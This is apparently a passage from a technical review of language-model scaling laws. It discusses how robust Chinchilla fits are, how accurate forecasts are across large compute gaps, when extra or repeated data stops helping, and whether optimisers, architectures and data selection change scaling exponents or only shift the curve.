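Counting parameters differently can also change the fitted curve. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the parameter counts in the original paper don't match the dimensions it lists for each network. The published counts differ from those given by a standard formula by 7.4% on average and by as much as 15.2%. The team repeated the fit with the published counts, the standard formula's counts, and a third set from a formula that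 nearly reproduces the published counts. None of the five constants changed significantly, and the best ratio stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter.

They then distorted the parameter counts to see how the fit would change. Multiplying every count by the same factor mostly changed the coefficient A and barely affected the exponents. Adding the same number to every count changed the fit much more, because an extra 40 million parameters nearly doubles the smallest model's count but barely changes the largest's. As the added number went from about −40 million to +40 million, the exponent for model size rose from 0.199 to 0.481 and the loss floor from 1.57 to 1.90. With a data exponent of 0.366, halving the reducible loss would take about 220 times the compute at the lower model-size exponent and 28 times at the higher one.

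This kind of error is realistic, since researchers disagree about whether to count embedding parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues cite an analysis by Pearce and Song in which including them raised the model-size exponent from 0.135 to 0.366. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that developers can still rely on Chinchilla's advice about how to split a compute budget. However, they tested the fitted constants and the best split, but not whether the formula correctly forecasts the loss of a larger run.

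### Predicting larger runs from smaller ones

The most direct test of a forecast is to fit the formula to runs that used little compute and compare its predictions with the results of runs that used much more. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* did this with the Chinchilla runs. The formula's errors were clearly larger when the largest test run used 50 times as much compute as the largest run in the fit than when the fit included every run. The errors grew further as this ratio increased.

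The same paper repeated the test on new runs, with models of up to 2 billion parameters and budgets of up to 6 × 10^19 operations. The three-term formula forecast well across a gap of about 20-fold, but its accuracy had dropped sharply once the gap reached 100-fold. At about 1,000-fold, its typical error was nearly 10% of the loss, compared with about 5% for the paper's own model, which also accounts for batch size and the noise it causes. On the runs used for fitting, the three-term formula was more accurate, with an error of about 1% compared with 4% for the paper's model.

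On a loss of 2 nats, an error of 10% would be 0.2 nats, which is more than the entire gain from 10^23 to 10^27 operations in the table above. Those test runs were tiny by commercial standards, and forecasts for larger models have been more accurate. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* fitted formulas to the Chinchilla runs with up to 4 billion parameters and predicted the loss of 23 runs with larger models. The average error was 1.34% for a power law and 0.79% for a formula that lets the slopes change with scale. On a loss of 2 nats, an error of 1.34% is still 0.027 nats, slightly more than the gain from the last step in the table.

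The best result so far comes from Delphi, a set of openly released models that the Marin team trained with one recipe at every scale. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the team published a forecast before training its largest model, which had 25 billion parameters and used 10^23 operations. The forecast relied on runs with 300 times less compute and came within 0.2% of the final loss. This is strong evidence that long-range forecasts can work when only scale changes, but it is a single run, and a developer who changes the data or architecture along the way can't count on the same accuracy.

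Good forecasts also depend on the fitting method. *Meta Models* (2026) used 81 of the smaller Delphi runs to predict seven larger ones, with budgets of 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 operations. The three-term formula missed by an average of 0.149 nats, while the Marin team's earlier forecast missed by only 0.018. The most accurate method, at 0.009 nats, fitted the three-term formula first and then used a flexible statistical model to predict the formula's errors. The same flexible model missed by 0.053 nats without the formula, so the formula was useful even though its own forecasts were poor. Another flexible method, also used to predict the formula's errors, missed by 0.128 nats. Even the most accurate method's error rose from 0.006 nats at 10^22 operations to 0.032 at 10^23.

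Barkeshli and colleagues also found that two flexible methods, a small neural network and kernel regression, predicted loss in the Chinchilla runs better than the three-term formula. They held out a random fifth of the runs, fitted the rest, and repeated this with 20 random splits. Both methods had little more than half the formula's mean squared error on the held-out runs. When they used the neural network to find the lowest loss at each compute budget, they got a compute exponent of 0.16 instead of 0.178, so halving the reducible loss would take about 76 times the compute instead of 49.

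Because the hidden runs were a random selection, most lay among the runs used for fitting. The test therefore shows that the formula has the wrong shape within the range of the data. It doesn't show that a neural network would forecast better at budgets far beyond that range, where a flexible method has no data to guide it. Another option is to change the formula. The alternative from Videau and colleagues cut the average error to between a third and two thirds of the three-term formula's. It also needed about a tenth of the compute for its test runs, because it could be fitted to a small selection of low-compute ones.

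### A thousandfold beyond the data

Suppose a developer has measured a loss of 2.032 at 10^23 operations and wants to predict the loss at 10^26. Besiroglu and colleagues' fit gives 1.880. The next table shows how that forecast changes with the exponent and the floor. In the last two rows, the exponent changes along with the floor so that the curve still passes through the measured loss with the same slope. Those curves would be hard to tell apart using runs near 10^23 operations.

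| Assumption | E | κ | Forecast loss at 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Besiroglu and colleagues' fit | 1.817 | 0.178 | 1.880 |
| Lower exponent | 1.817 | 0.16 | 1.888 |
| Higher exponent | 1.817 | 0.20 | 1.871 |
| Lower floor | 1.717 | 0.122 | 1.853 |
| Higher floor | 1.917 | 0.334 | 1.929 |

Changing only the exponent moves the forecast by less than 0.01 nats, but the curve is so flat near the floor that a tiny error in loss corresponds to a large error in the estimated compute. To reach a loss of 1.880, the developer needs 1,000 times the compute if κ is 0.178, about 2,200 times if it is 0.16, and about 470 times if it is 0.20.

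Changing the floor matters more in both respects. If the floor is 0.1 nats higher, a third of the expected gain disappears, and a loss of 1.880 is unreachable because it is below the floor. If the floor is 0.1 nats lower, the outlook at this distance improves despite the lower exponent, because more of the loss is reducible. An error of 0.1 nats is about three times the standard error that Besiroglu and colleagues report for E, but estimates from the Chinchilla runs have differed by about twice that much.

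Real fits disagree by similar amounts. At 10^27 operations, the original Chinchilla fit with unrounded constants predicts a loss of 1.76 and the corrected fit predicts 1.86. Putting back the five outliers that Besiroglu and colleagues dropped raises the forecast to about 1.92. Those five runs, out of 245, change the forecast by nearly three times the expected gain from the final tenfold increase in compute. The three fits agree somewhat better on how much the loss should fall between 10^23 and 10^27 operations, with estimates of 0.22, 0.17 and 0.14 nats.

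More careful fitting can remove only part of this uncertainty, because several curves pass close to all of the runs. When Mlodozeniec and Frei started the fitting procedure from more points, the range of forecasts usually narrowed. For the Llama 3 runs, however, 32 starting points happened to give a better fit than 3,125.

Zhao and Ren point out that uncertainty in the exponent widens a forecast in proportion to the logarithm of the distance from the data, and that having to estimate the floor widens it further. They suggest leaving the largest of the small runs out of the fit and checking whether the curve predicts them. If the curve's errors drift steadily in one direction as the runs get larger, the slope or the floor is wrong, and the developer can find this out before starting the full-scale run.

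## When does more data stop helping?

In the three-term formula, more data always lowers the loss, but for a model of fixed size the gain from each extra token shrinks quickly. Extra data stops helping much when the data term is small compared with the model-size term, or too small to matter for the model's purpose. This assumes the extra data is new text similar to what the model has already seen. Repeating a corpus a few times works almost as well, and text from a field the model has barely seen can help far more.

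### A test for when to stop

Doubling the tokens takes the same compute as doubling the parameters. In the fit by Besiroglu and colleagues, doubling the tokens removes 22% of the data term B/D^β, and doubling the parameters removes 21% of the model-size term A/N^α. A developer can therefore compare the two terms and add tokens if the data term is larger or parameters if the model-size term is larger. More data is pointless if the whole data term is smaller than any difference in loss the developer cares about.

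For a model with a billion parameters, the model-size term is 0.357 nats. Doubling the parameters would lower the loss by 0.077 nats, however many tokens the model is trained on. The table shows the effect of adding data.

| Training tokens | Data term | Gain from doubling the tokens | Gain from one more billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 0.356 | 0.080 | 0.0063 |
| 200 billion | 0.153 | 0.034 | 0.00028 |
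| 2 trillion | 0.066 | 0.015 | 0.000012 |
| 20 trillion | 0.028 | 0.006 | 0.0000005 |

With D training tokens, the gain from one more is proportional to 1/D^(1+β), so it falls about 23-fold whenever the data grows tenfold. The data and model-size terms of the loss are equal at 20 billion tokens, and the compute-optimal amount is about 23 billion. At 2 trillion tokens, unlimited further text would lower the loss by only 0.066 nats, less than doubling the model's size would.

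Suppose the smallest reduction in loss worth having is 0.02 nats, about as much as the loss varies between random seeds. Beyond about 900 billion tokens, doubling the data lowers the loss by less than that. The whole data term doesn't fall below 0.02 nats until about 50 trillion tokens.

The formula adds a model-size term and a data term, so it probably overstates how much extra data helps small models that have already seen a lot. In *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) trained models with 60 million to 778 million parameters on 12.5 to 1,600 tokens per parameter, counting repeats. Adding the terms gave an error about three times larger than that of a formula in which the larger term dominates. In the latter formula, once the data term is half the size of the model-size term, shrinking it further lowers the loss only about a seventh as much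 as addition implies.

The same interaction appears when data is scarce. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 100 million to 400 million distinct tokens. They found that a larger corpus lowered the loss more for large models, whereas the three-term formula predicts the same reduction at every model size.

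### Why developers train small models for so long

Developers routinely train small models far past the compute-optimal point. Among 257 published models that Huang and colleagues checked, the median dense model with 1 billion to 10 billion parameters was trained on 1,040 tokens per parameter, about fifty times the ratio used for Chinchilla. The median was 6,800 for smaller models and 210 for those with 10 billion to 100 billion parameters.

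Developers may train a small model on more data than is compute-optimal because a smaller model costs less to use. They pay for training once but pay for computation every time the model reads or writes a token, and that cost is proportional to the number of parameters. According to Besiroglu and colleagues' fit, a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens reaches a loss of 2.24. A compute-optimal model reaches the same loss with 4.2 billion parameters and 89 billion tokens, using less than a fifth of the training compute.

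But the larger model uses about 8.4 billion operations per token, compared with 2 billion for the smaller one. The smaller model makes up for its extra training compute after processing about 1.5 trillion tokens in use. A service that processes 10 billion tokens a day would reach that total in five months. These figures are rough, because 2 trillion tokens is four times the length of the longest run in the fit.

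*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason for training the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 1,900 tokens per parameter. Some systems also generate many answers to each question and keep the best, which multiplies the compute used per question. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) finds that this strengthens the case for training small models for a long time. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites improvements from further training beyond 10,000 tokens per parameter.

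### What repeated text is worth

A developer who runs out of text can train on the same text again. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, some for as many as 1,500 passes over the data. In one comparison, they trained two models with 8.7 billion parameters for 178 billion tokens each, one on fresh text only and the other on four passes over 44 billion tokens. The Final loss was just 0.5% higher for the model trained on repeated text.

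They summarised the results by converting repeated text into an equivalent amount of fresh text:

D′ = U + U × r × (1 − e^(−R/r))

Repeated text is worth as much as U + Ur(1 − e^(−R/r)) tokens of fresh text, where U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and r is a fitted constant of about 15. Four passes over a corpus are worth 3.7 corpora of fresh text, sixteen passes are worth 10.5, and no number of passes is worth more than 16. With Besiroglu and colleagues' exponent, reaching that limit would reduce the loss's data term by 64% from its value after one pass.

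This formula allows repetition to become useless but not harmful, whereas in practice too many passes raise the loss on new text because the model memorises its training data. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of models for up to 16 passes and added a penalty for this effect. The simplest version of the penalty is proportional to R × N/U, so it grows with the number of repeats (R) and the size of the model (N), and shrinks with the amount of distinct text (U).

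The penalty changes how a developer should spend compute on a fixed corpus. Lovelace and colleagues used three formulas to choose model sizes and numbers of passes for 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations, then trained the resulting models. With the original Chinchilla formula, the model had 700 million parameters, trained for ten passes and reached a loss of 3.02. With Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, it had 950 million parameters, trained for seven passes and reached a loss of 2.96. With the formula that includes the penalty, it had 2.2 billion parameters, trained for three passes and reached a loss of 2.88.

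In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) trained models with 23 million to 361 million parameters on repeated text and calculated how much fresh text the same model would need to reach the same loss. A token seen a second time was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of all repeated tokens fell to half after four or five passes when models processed up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter.

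Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, report the opposite trend, with repeats losing value as the number of tokens per parameter rises. But they inferred that value from a fitted formula, and Chai and Xiong point out that where the loss curve is flat, an error of a few thousandths in the fitted loss greatly changes how much fresh text the repeats seem to be worth. Chai and Xiong found no consistent trend when they applied the same method to their own runs, so their direct measurements are more convincing.

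The order of the text also matters. Repeating each part of the corpus several times before moving to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with spreading the same number of repeats over full passes. That is roughly 1.4 nats per token, more than most gains in this field.

### A fixed corpus and unlimited compute

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how low the loss could go with only 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on compute. With standard settings, the best loss was 3.75. More passes over the data eventually made models worse, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

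Much of that limit came from the training settings. With weight decay up to 30 times the usual strength and 8 to 16 passes over the text, larger models kept improving, and their loss fell towards an estimated limit of 3.43. Ensembling, which means training several models from different random starts and averaging their outputs, helped further. As both the number and size of the models grow, the estimated limit is 3.17, which the standard recipe would need about 5.2 times as much text to match. The team actually trained an ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, and it did as well as the standard recipe would with 3.75 times as much text.

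Other teams found similar improvements. In Lovelace and colleagues' experiments, stronger weight decay reduced the overfitting penalty by about 70%. Xu and colleagues trained a model with 257 million parameters on 100 million distinct tokens, and cut the loss from 3.88 to 3.42 by jointly tuning the weight decay, the learning rate and the number of passes over the data.

*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) reproduced Lovelace's recipe on 100 million tokens. The loss reached a minimum of 3.35 nats at 10^19 operations and rose with more compute. Adjusting the settings for each model size and number of passes lowered the loss at the same compute to 3.27. With ensembles, the loss fell below 3.20 at 10^20 operations and continued to improve with compute.

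Using compute better does not remove the need for text. Kim and colleagues repeated their experiment with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens. As the amount of text grew, the lowest attainable loss for each of the three recipes fell toward a floor of 1.89 to 1.96 nats, with an exponent of 0.23 to 0.24. Halving the loss above the floor would therefore take about 18 to 20 times as much distinct text. This estimate is fragile because each fit has three constants and only four data points, most of which are themselves extrapolated limits.

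### Steps or new text?

These experiments can test Liu and Gore's claim that training is limited more by steps than by distinct text. Chai and Xiong paired each repeated run with a run of the same model on the same total number of tokens, all of them fresh. Across model sizes, the extra loss from repetition was close to

0.02 × (R × N/U)^1.07 bits per byte

where N includes the embedding parameters. One bit per byte is about 3 nats per token for the tokens they used. The table converts the formula to nats per token for a model whose embeddings are a negligible share of its parameters.

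| Passes | Extra loss at 20 tokens per parameter in total | Extra loss at 300 tokens per parameter in total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.0003 |
| 4 | 0.035 | 0.002 |
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| 16 | 0.87 | 0.05 |

Replacing three quarters of the text with repeats barely raises the loss of a small model trained for a long time. The increase may be even smaller in larger models. Muennighoff and colleagues' model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes over its data at about 20 tokens per parameter, and its loss was 0.5% higher than without repeats, or about 0.01 nats on a loss of 2.

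Huang and colleagues' results for their largest model agree. One pass over 12.5 tokens per parameter gave a loss of 2.205. Four passes over the same text gave 2.095, and one pass over four times as much fresh text gave 2.088, so repeating the text gave 94% of the improvement that fresh text did. Two passes over 50 tokens per parameter gave the same loss as one pass over 100, to within 0.001 nats. They tuned the settings separately for each amount of distinct text, so the number of steps may have differed somewhat between runs.

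Over the first few passes, then, models are limited more by the number of training steps than by the amount of text, as Liu and Gore argued. This does not confirm that softmax is the cause, because any theory in which one pass leaves much of the text unlearned predicts the same result. After many passes, the amount of distinct text becomes the limit. Kim and colleagues' best estimate of the loss from training on 200 million tokens with unlimited compute is still more than a nat above the floor, whereas it would be close to the floor if only steps mattered.

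### How much text is left?

Baron and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Villalobos and colleagues that the training sets of large language models would be as large as the stock of public human-written text in 2026. Kim and colleagues cite figures showing that web text grows by about 3% a year, while the compute used for pretraining quadruples each year. In Besiroglu and colleagues' fit, when compute quadruples, the best split between model size and data uses about twice as many tokens.

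If the stock of text stayed constant, four passes over it would supply enough data for about two years of that growth, and Muennighoff's ceiling of 16 passes would supply enough for about four. The shortage matters mainly for the largest models. A billion-parameter model already trained on 2 trillion tokens would gain little from more text of the same kind.

Machine-written text can extend a corpus, but it does not always work better than repeating the original documents. Qin and colleagues had a model with 1.7 billion parameters write up to 16 paraphrases of each document. In their fit, at 20 fresh tokens per parameter, paraphrasing works better than repetition for models with fewer than about 50 million parameters and worse for those with more than about 190 million. They predict that paraphrasing becomes ineffective at 7 billion parameters, but the models they trained had at most 600 million,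 and a stronger paraphraser might give better results. They also cite a study in which a mixture with about 30% rephrased text made training five to ten times faster.

Kim and colleagues got a clear gain from training on model-generated text. They trained a model with 300 million parameters on their 200 million tokens, had it generate new text, and trained a fresh model of the same size on both the original and the generated text. The new model reached a loss of about 3.43, compared with 3.57 for the best model of that size trained on the original text alone. The first model was trained only on the original text, so the text it generated can't have added facts from outside the corpus. It must have helped the second model learn more from the same text.

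### More of the same, or something new

A model may have seen plenty of one kind of text and very little of another, but a single data term depends only on the total number of tokens. Suppose a model has trained on a trillion tokens of general web text and a billion tokens of medical text, and its loss on each falls separately according to Besiroglu and colleagues' data term. That term is then 0.085 nats for web text and 1.06 for medical text.

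An extra medical token lowers the loss on medical text about 12,500 times as much as an extra web token lowers the loss on web text. Even if medical text makes up only 1% of the model's use, the medical token reduces the average loss about 126 times as much as the web token does. A developer who measures loss only on web text would see almost none of this benefit.

The true ratio is smaller because kinds of text overlap. For example, a model also learns grammar and some medicine from web pages. This overlap can be useful. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing Python code into English text could help as much as doubling the number of tokens, even on tests that contained only natural language.

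Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, describe more than 2,000 training runs that mixed scarce text (German, French, Swahili or specialised text such as mathematics) with plentiful general text, mostly in English. The best number of passes over the scarce text reached 15 to 20, far more than is best when a developer repeats the whole corpus, because the general text kept supplying fresh tokens.

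Widening the scarce set often worked better than repeating it. In one experiment, Sedova and colleagues ranked web documents by quality and treated the best ones as the scarce set. After 30 billion tokens of training, the best loss was 2.80 with the top 1% of documents, which contained 26 million tokens, and 2.33 with a set drawn from the top 10%. In shorter runs, a set from the top 5% did better than the one from the top 10%, so variety became more valuable as the model used up the smaller set.

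A new kind of text can substantially improve a model that has already finished pretraining, but these gains also diminish as the data grows. Kim and colleagues continued training a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. With default settings, its average score on three mathematics tests rose from 24% to 31%. With smaller batches and several passes over the same text, it reached 36%. Default training on 73 billion tokens raised the score to 39%, so the additional 69 billion tokens added only slightly more than the first 4 billion had.

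## Can better methods change the exponent, or only shift the curve?

Most improvements in training methods seem to lower the reducible loss by a similar proportion at every scale, which leaves the exponent roughly unchanged. The move from recurrent networks to transformers is the clearest exception. Shifting the curve is still valuable, because when the exponent is small, a slightly lower coefficient reduces the loss as much as a large increase in data or compute would.

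Hestness and colleagues concluded in 2017 that better architectures and optimisers lower the curve without making it steeper. Their evidence was narrow, since all the language models they compared were recurrent. Most of their fits also left out the irreducible loss, which can hide a change in the exponent. Suppose half of a model's loss is irreducible and a better optimiser cuts the total by 5%. The reducible share then falls from 50% to 47%, so the fitted exponent should fall by about 5% if the true exponent is unchanged. If the fitted exponent stays the same, the true exponent has risen by about 6%.

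### What a lower coefficient is worth

When reducible loss is a coefficient divided by x^p, cutting the coefficient by 10% has the same effect as multiplying the resource x by (1/0.9)^(1/p). With Besiroglu and colleagues' exponents, a 10% cut in the data coefficient B is equivalent to 33% more data, and a 10% cut in the model-size coefficient A is equivalent to 35% more parameters. A method that achieves both is equivalent to about 80% more compute, since 1.33 × 1.35 is 1.8. Using the compute exponent of 0.178 as p gives the same result.

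A shift saves more compute when the exponent is lower. If α and β were both 1/2, the same 10% cut would have the same effect as using only 52% more compute. With the exponents that Ludziejewski and colleagues found for dense models, it would have the same effect as using three times as much compute.

The same arithmetic makes large savings in compute look small on a graph of loss. At a compute exponent of 0.178, a method that halves the compute needed to reach a given loss lowers the reducible loss by only 12% at a fixed budget. For a compute-optimal model at 10^25 operations, this reduction is about 0.01 nats.

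### How to recognise a steeper curve

A shift saves the same factor of compute at every scale, while a steeper curve saves more as budgets grow. If a new method raises the compute exponent from κ to κ′, the factor it saves grows in proportion to

C^(κ′/κ − 1)

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers in which mixtures of experts reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 operations and a factor of 4 at 10^25. If κ starts at 0.178, raising it to 0.198 would make the reduction grow by that much. A change this small would be hard to see in a fitted exponent, so it is better to compare the compute that two methods need at several budgets than to compare their exponents.

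### Architectures

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) made this comparison for transformers and LSTMs, the recurrent networks that Hestness and colleagues used. It subtracted a floor of 1.9 from the loss and fitted a power law to the best runs of each type from 10^16 operations upwards. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a floor-adjusted loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. The transformer's curve is therefore steeper, although this result depends on both architectures approaching the same floor.

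Later changes to the transformer look more like shifts in the curve than changes to its exponent. In the same experiments, the advantage of a modern transformer over an older design stayed roughly constant with scale, as did the advantage of Adam, the standard family of optimisers, over plain stochastic gradient descent.

Mixtures of experts may be another exception. The two studies that compared them with dense models differ on the exponent for model size, but both sets of fits imply a higher compute exponent for mixtures. It rises from 0.095 to 0.10 in Ludziejewski and colleagues' fits with 32 experts, and from 0.16 to 0.24 in Shukor and colleagues'. The second increase is less reliable because the mixtures also had a higher fitted floor, which raises the fitted exponents.

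### Optimisers

Newer optimisers such as Muon change the direction of each update as well as its size. In *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026) compared four of them with AdamW, a common version of Adam. They trained over 250 models with 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters on 30 to 200 tokens per parameter. Fitting the three-term formula separately for each optimiser gave the following values.

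| Optimiser | Model-size exponent | Data exponent | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.49 | 0.38 | 2.11 |
| Muon | 0.40 | 0.27 | 1.90 |
| Scion | 0.34 | 0.24 | 1.80 |
| Shampoo | 0.46 | 0.27 | 2.00 |
| SOAP | 0.44 | 0.26 | 2.00 |

Volkova and colleagues conclude that comparing optimisers by their separately fitted exponents is unreliable. When they left out one run at a time and refitted, the constants changed a lot while the curves barely moved. AdamW's fitted exponents give it the steepest curve, which taken literally would mean that the newer optimisers make scaling worse, but AdamW also has the highest fitted floor, which pushes its exponents up.

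Their alternative fits the exponents and the floor once, for AdamW, and gives every other optimiser two constants, one that multiplies the number of parameters and one that multiplies the number of tokens. The formula therefore treats each optimiser as AdamW with a somewhat larger model or dataset. It was more stable and predicted larger runs better. This result favours a shift in the curve over a change in the exponent, but doesn't prove it, because the formula assumes equal exponents and a small difference between them could go unnoticed over this range.

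Volkova and colleagues cite one study in which Muon was up to twice as efficient as AdamW in compute-optimal training, and another in which the data savings from newer optimisers shrank as models grew. A steeper curve would make the savings grow with model size. The savings can also vanish if developers don't adjust the learning rate and weight decay correctly for larger models.

Lee, Basil and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling*, found a reason tuning matters so much. They trained a single softmax layer with seven optimisers and split its loss into two parts. The first part arises because the scores are still too close together, and the second because the weights point in slightly wrong directions. With plain stochastic gradient descent, both parts fell over training with an exponent of about 1/3. With Adam, the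 exponent was 0.48 for the first part and only 0.08 for the second.

A higher learning rate shrinks the first part and enlarges the second, so Adam's best learning rate falls as the amount of data grows. When the team tuned the learning rate for each amount of data, the lowest loss fell with an exponent of 0.341 for both optimisers. The other five gave similar results, and learning-rate schedules changed only the coefficient. A developer who scales up training with Adam without retuning the learning rate could therefore see a lower exponent than Adam can achieve. The experiment supports the theory that softmax fixes the exponent, but only in a very simple case with 32 inputs and 128 possible outputs.

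In a different simple model, by contrast, the optimizer does change the exponent. Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, trained models that learn only how to weight a fixed set of random features. On data with a spectrum like that of natural language, the model-size exponent was about 0.12 for gradient descent and 0.31 for the natural gradient, which rescales updates to account for the problem's curvature. Halving the loss would take about 320 times as many parameters with gradient descent and about 9 times as many with the natural gradient.

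The likely reason is that gradient descent learns the weaker directions in the data very slowly, and the natural gradient learns them faster. Adam already does some of this rescaling, so language models may have less to gain. Ramani and Jain leave open whether the effect holds for large language models, and note recent evidence that the advantage may shrink with scale.

In these three studies, only Volkova and colleagues trained language models. Their largest runs used about 3 × 10^21 operations, tens of thousands of times fewer than 10^26.

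### Letting the features change

Theories based on fixed features underestimate how fast ordinary networks improve with compute. In *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2025) worked out how much faster a network learns if its features change during training.

Suppose that with fixed features the loss falls with training time as t^(−p). The team calls a task hard if p is below 1. On such tasks the weights have to keep growing to fit the target, and in the model, larger weights strengthen the features, which speeds up all further learning. If the loss now falls as t^(−χ), then t steps achieve as much as about t^(2−χ) steps with fixed features. The loss after that many fixed-feature steps is t^(−p(2−χ)), and both expressions describe the same loss, so

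χ = p(2 − χ), which gives χ = 2p/(1 + p)

A value of p = 0.1 nearly doubles to 0.18, and p = 0.4 rises to 0.57. The exponent for training time does not change on easy tasks, where p is above 1, and the exponent for model size does not change on hard tasks.

Experiments on small networks supported the theory. The team trained simple networks to fit functions on a circle and convolutional networks to classify images, and the exponents improved on hard tasks but not on easy ones. For the earlier task of telling animals from objects, the fixed-feature theory gives a compute exponent of 0.05, while the new formula gives about 0.07, which is closer to what ordinary networks achieved.

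Bordelon and colleagues argue that most real datasets are hard in this sense. But language models already change their features as they train, so their measured exponents presumably include this gain. The theory helps explain why neural networks learn faster than fixed-feature methods, but it doesn't give developers a way to increase the exponent further.

### Rules for scaling up a network

Developers can also influence how much the features change by choosing the parameterisation, a rule for adjusting the initial weights and learning rates as a network gets wider. The maximal update parameterisation, or µP, keeps these changes about the same size at every width. Barkeshli and colleagues found a model-size exponent of about 0.5 with µP in two- and four-layer transformers, compared with 0.35 in two-layer transformers with the standard parameterisation.

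They call this evidence preliminary. The µP models used a context of 50 tokens instead of 100 and training batches of 100 sequences instead of 512, so µP, the shorter context or the smaller batches could be responsible. The data exponent of the two-layer models was also lower, at 0.41 instead of 0.51. Combining the exponents gives a compute exponent of 0.23 with µP and 0.21 without it. Halving the reducible loss would take about 22 times the compute with µP and 28 times without it, a much smaller improvement than the model-size exponent suggests.

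*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) cites a comparison between µP and a newer rule called CompleteP. The apparent compute exponent was 0.051 for µP and 0.056 for CompleteP. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, the difference would about double the compute that CompleteP saves. If the difference lasted, the curve would really be steeper, but a difference of 0.005 could easily come from the choice of runs.

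### Choosing what to train on

Selecting data could raise the exponent because a random sample contains many repeats. In Hutter's model of rare patterns, the share of unfamiliar cases falls as n^(−a/(1+a)) with n random examples. If a developer could pick one example of each of the n most common patterns, that share would fall as about n^(−a). With a = 0.58, the exponent rises from 0.366 to 0.58, and halving the loss takes 3.3 times as many examples instead of 6.7.

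But the developer has to find those examples first. The n-th most common pattern appears about once in every n^(1+a) raw examples, so selecting ten times as many useful examples requires a pool about 38 times as large. In this model, selection improves the return on compute but does not help a developer who is short of raw data.

*Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher et al., 2022) derives an even larger gain for a simple classifier. The classifier's error can fall exponentially with the number of examples kept if the developer ranks examples well by difficulty and discards a larger share as the pool grows. The paper also reports faster-than-power-law improvement in image classifiers, but most existing ranking methods worked poorly on ImageNet.

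For language models, the evidence that data selection saves compute is stronger than the evidence that it changes the exponent. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of public model recipes and public text collections, one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 operations, the newer text reduced the compute needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 12.0, and the newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent.

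Patel and Han suspect that better filtering helps large models less. Large models have the capacity to learn from mediocre text, and strict filtering leaves so little text that they would have to repeat it dozens of times. If so, the savings shrink with scale and the curve gets shallower. They also think their figures understate the value of newer recipes, many of which made it possible to train much larger models.

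The experiments on a fixed corpus with unlimited compute also suggest that better methods shift the curve rather than change the exponent. Kim and colleagues' three recipes reached very different losses on the same text, but their limiting losses fell with nearly the same exponent as the amount of text grew.

### How fast methods have improved

Repeated shifts of the curve can make up for a low exponent. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into a single capability scale, so that models can be compared even if they were tested on different ones. Epoch AI, which developed the scale, used it with estimates of training compute and found that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year.

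Other estimates differ widely. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues of about 3 times a year, but its own estimate for recent models is 16 to 60 times a year. It tracks the models that reached each capability level with the least compute, and includes gains from post-training. The last column below shows how quickly the reducible loss would halve at a fixed compute budget if each gain applied fully to pretraining loss and κ were 0.178.

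| Estimate | Period | Efficiency gain per year | Years to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, data and recipes combined | 2019–2025 | 1.9 times | 6.2 |
| Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate | 2012–2023 | 3 times | 3.5 |
| Epoch AI | Recent frontier models | 6 times | 2.2 |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | 2023–2025 | 16–60 times | 1.4–1.0 |

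If the compute needed for a training run falls sixfold each year, a run that costs $490 million today would cost $10 million in a little over two years, at the same price per operation.

Shifts that occur while budgets are growing can also look like a steeper curve. If compute budgets quadrupled and methods became six times as efficient each year, effective compute would grow 24-fold a year. Someone who plotted each year's best model against its actual compute would find an exponent of about 0.41, although the exponent for any single method would still be 0.178. The higher figure would last only as long as researchers kept finding improvements at that pace.

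Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. He also says that public estimates of the compute used for Claude models have typically been too high. If outsiders overestimate compute more for recent models than for older ones, estimates like Epoch AI's understate the gain in efficiency.

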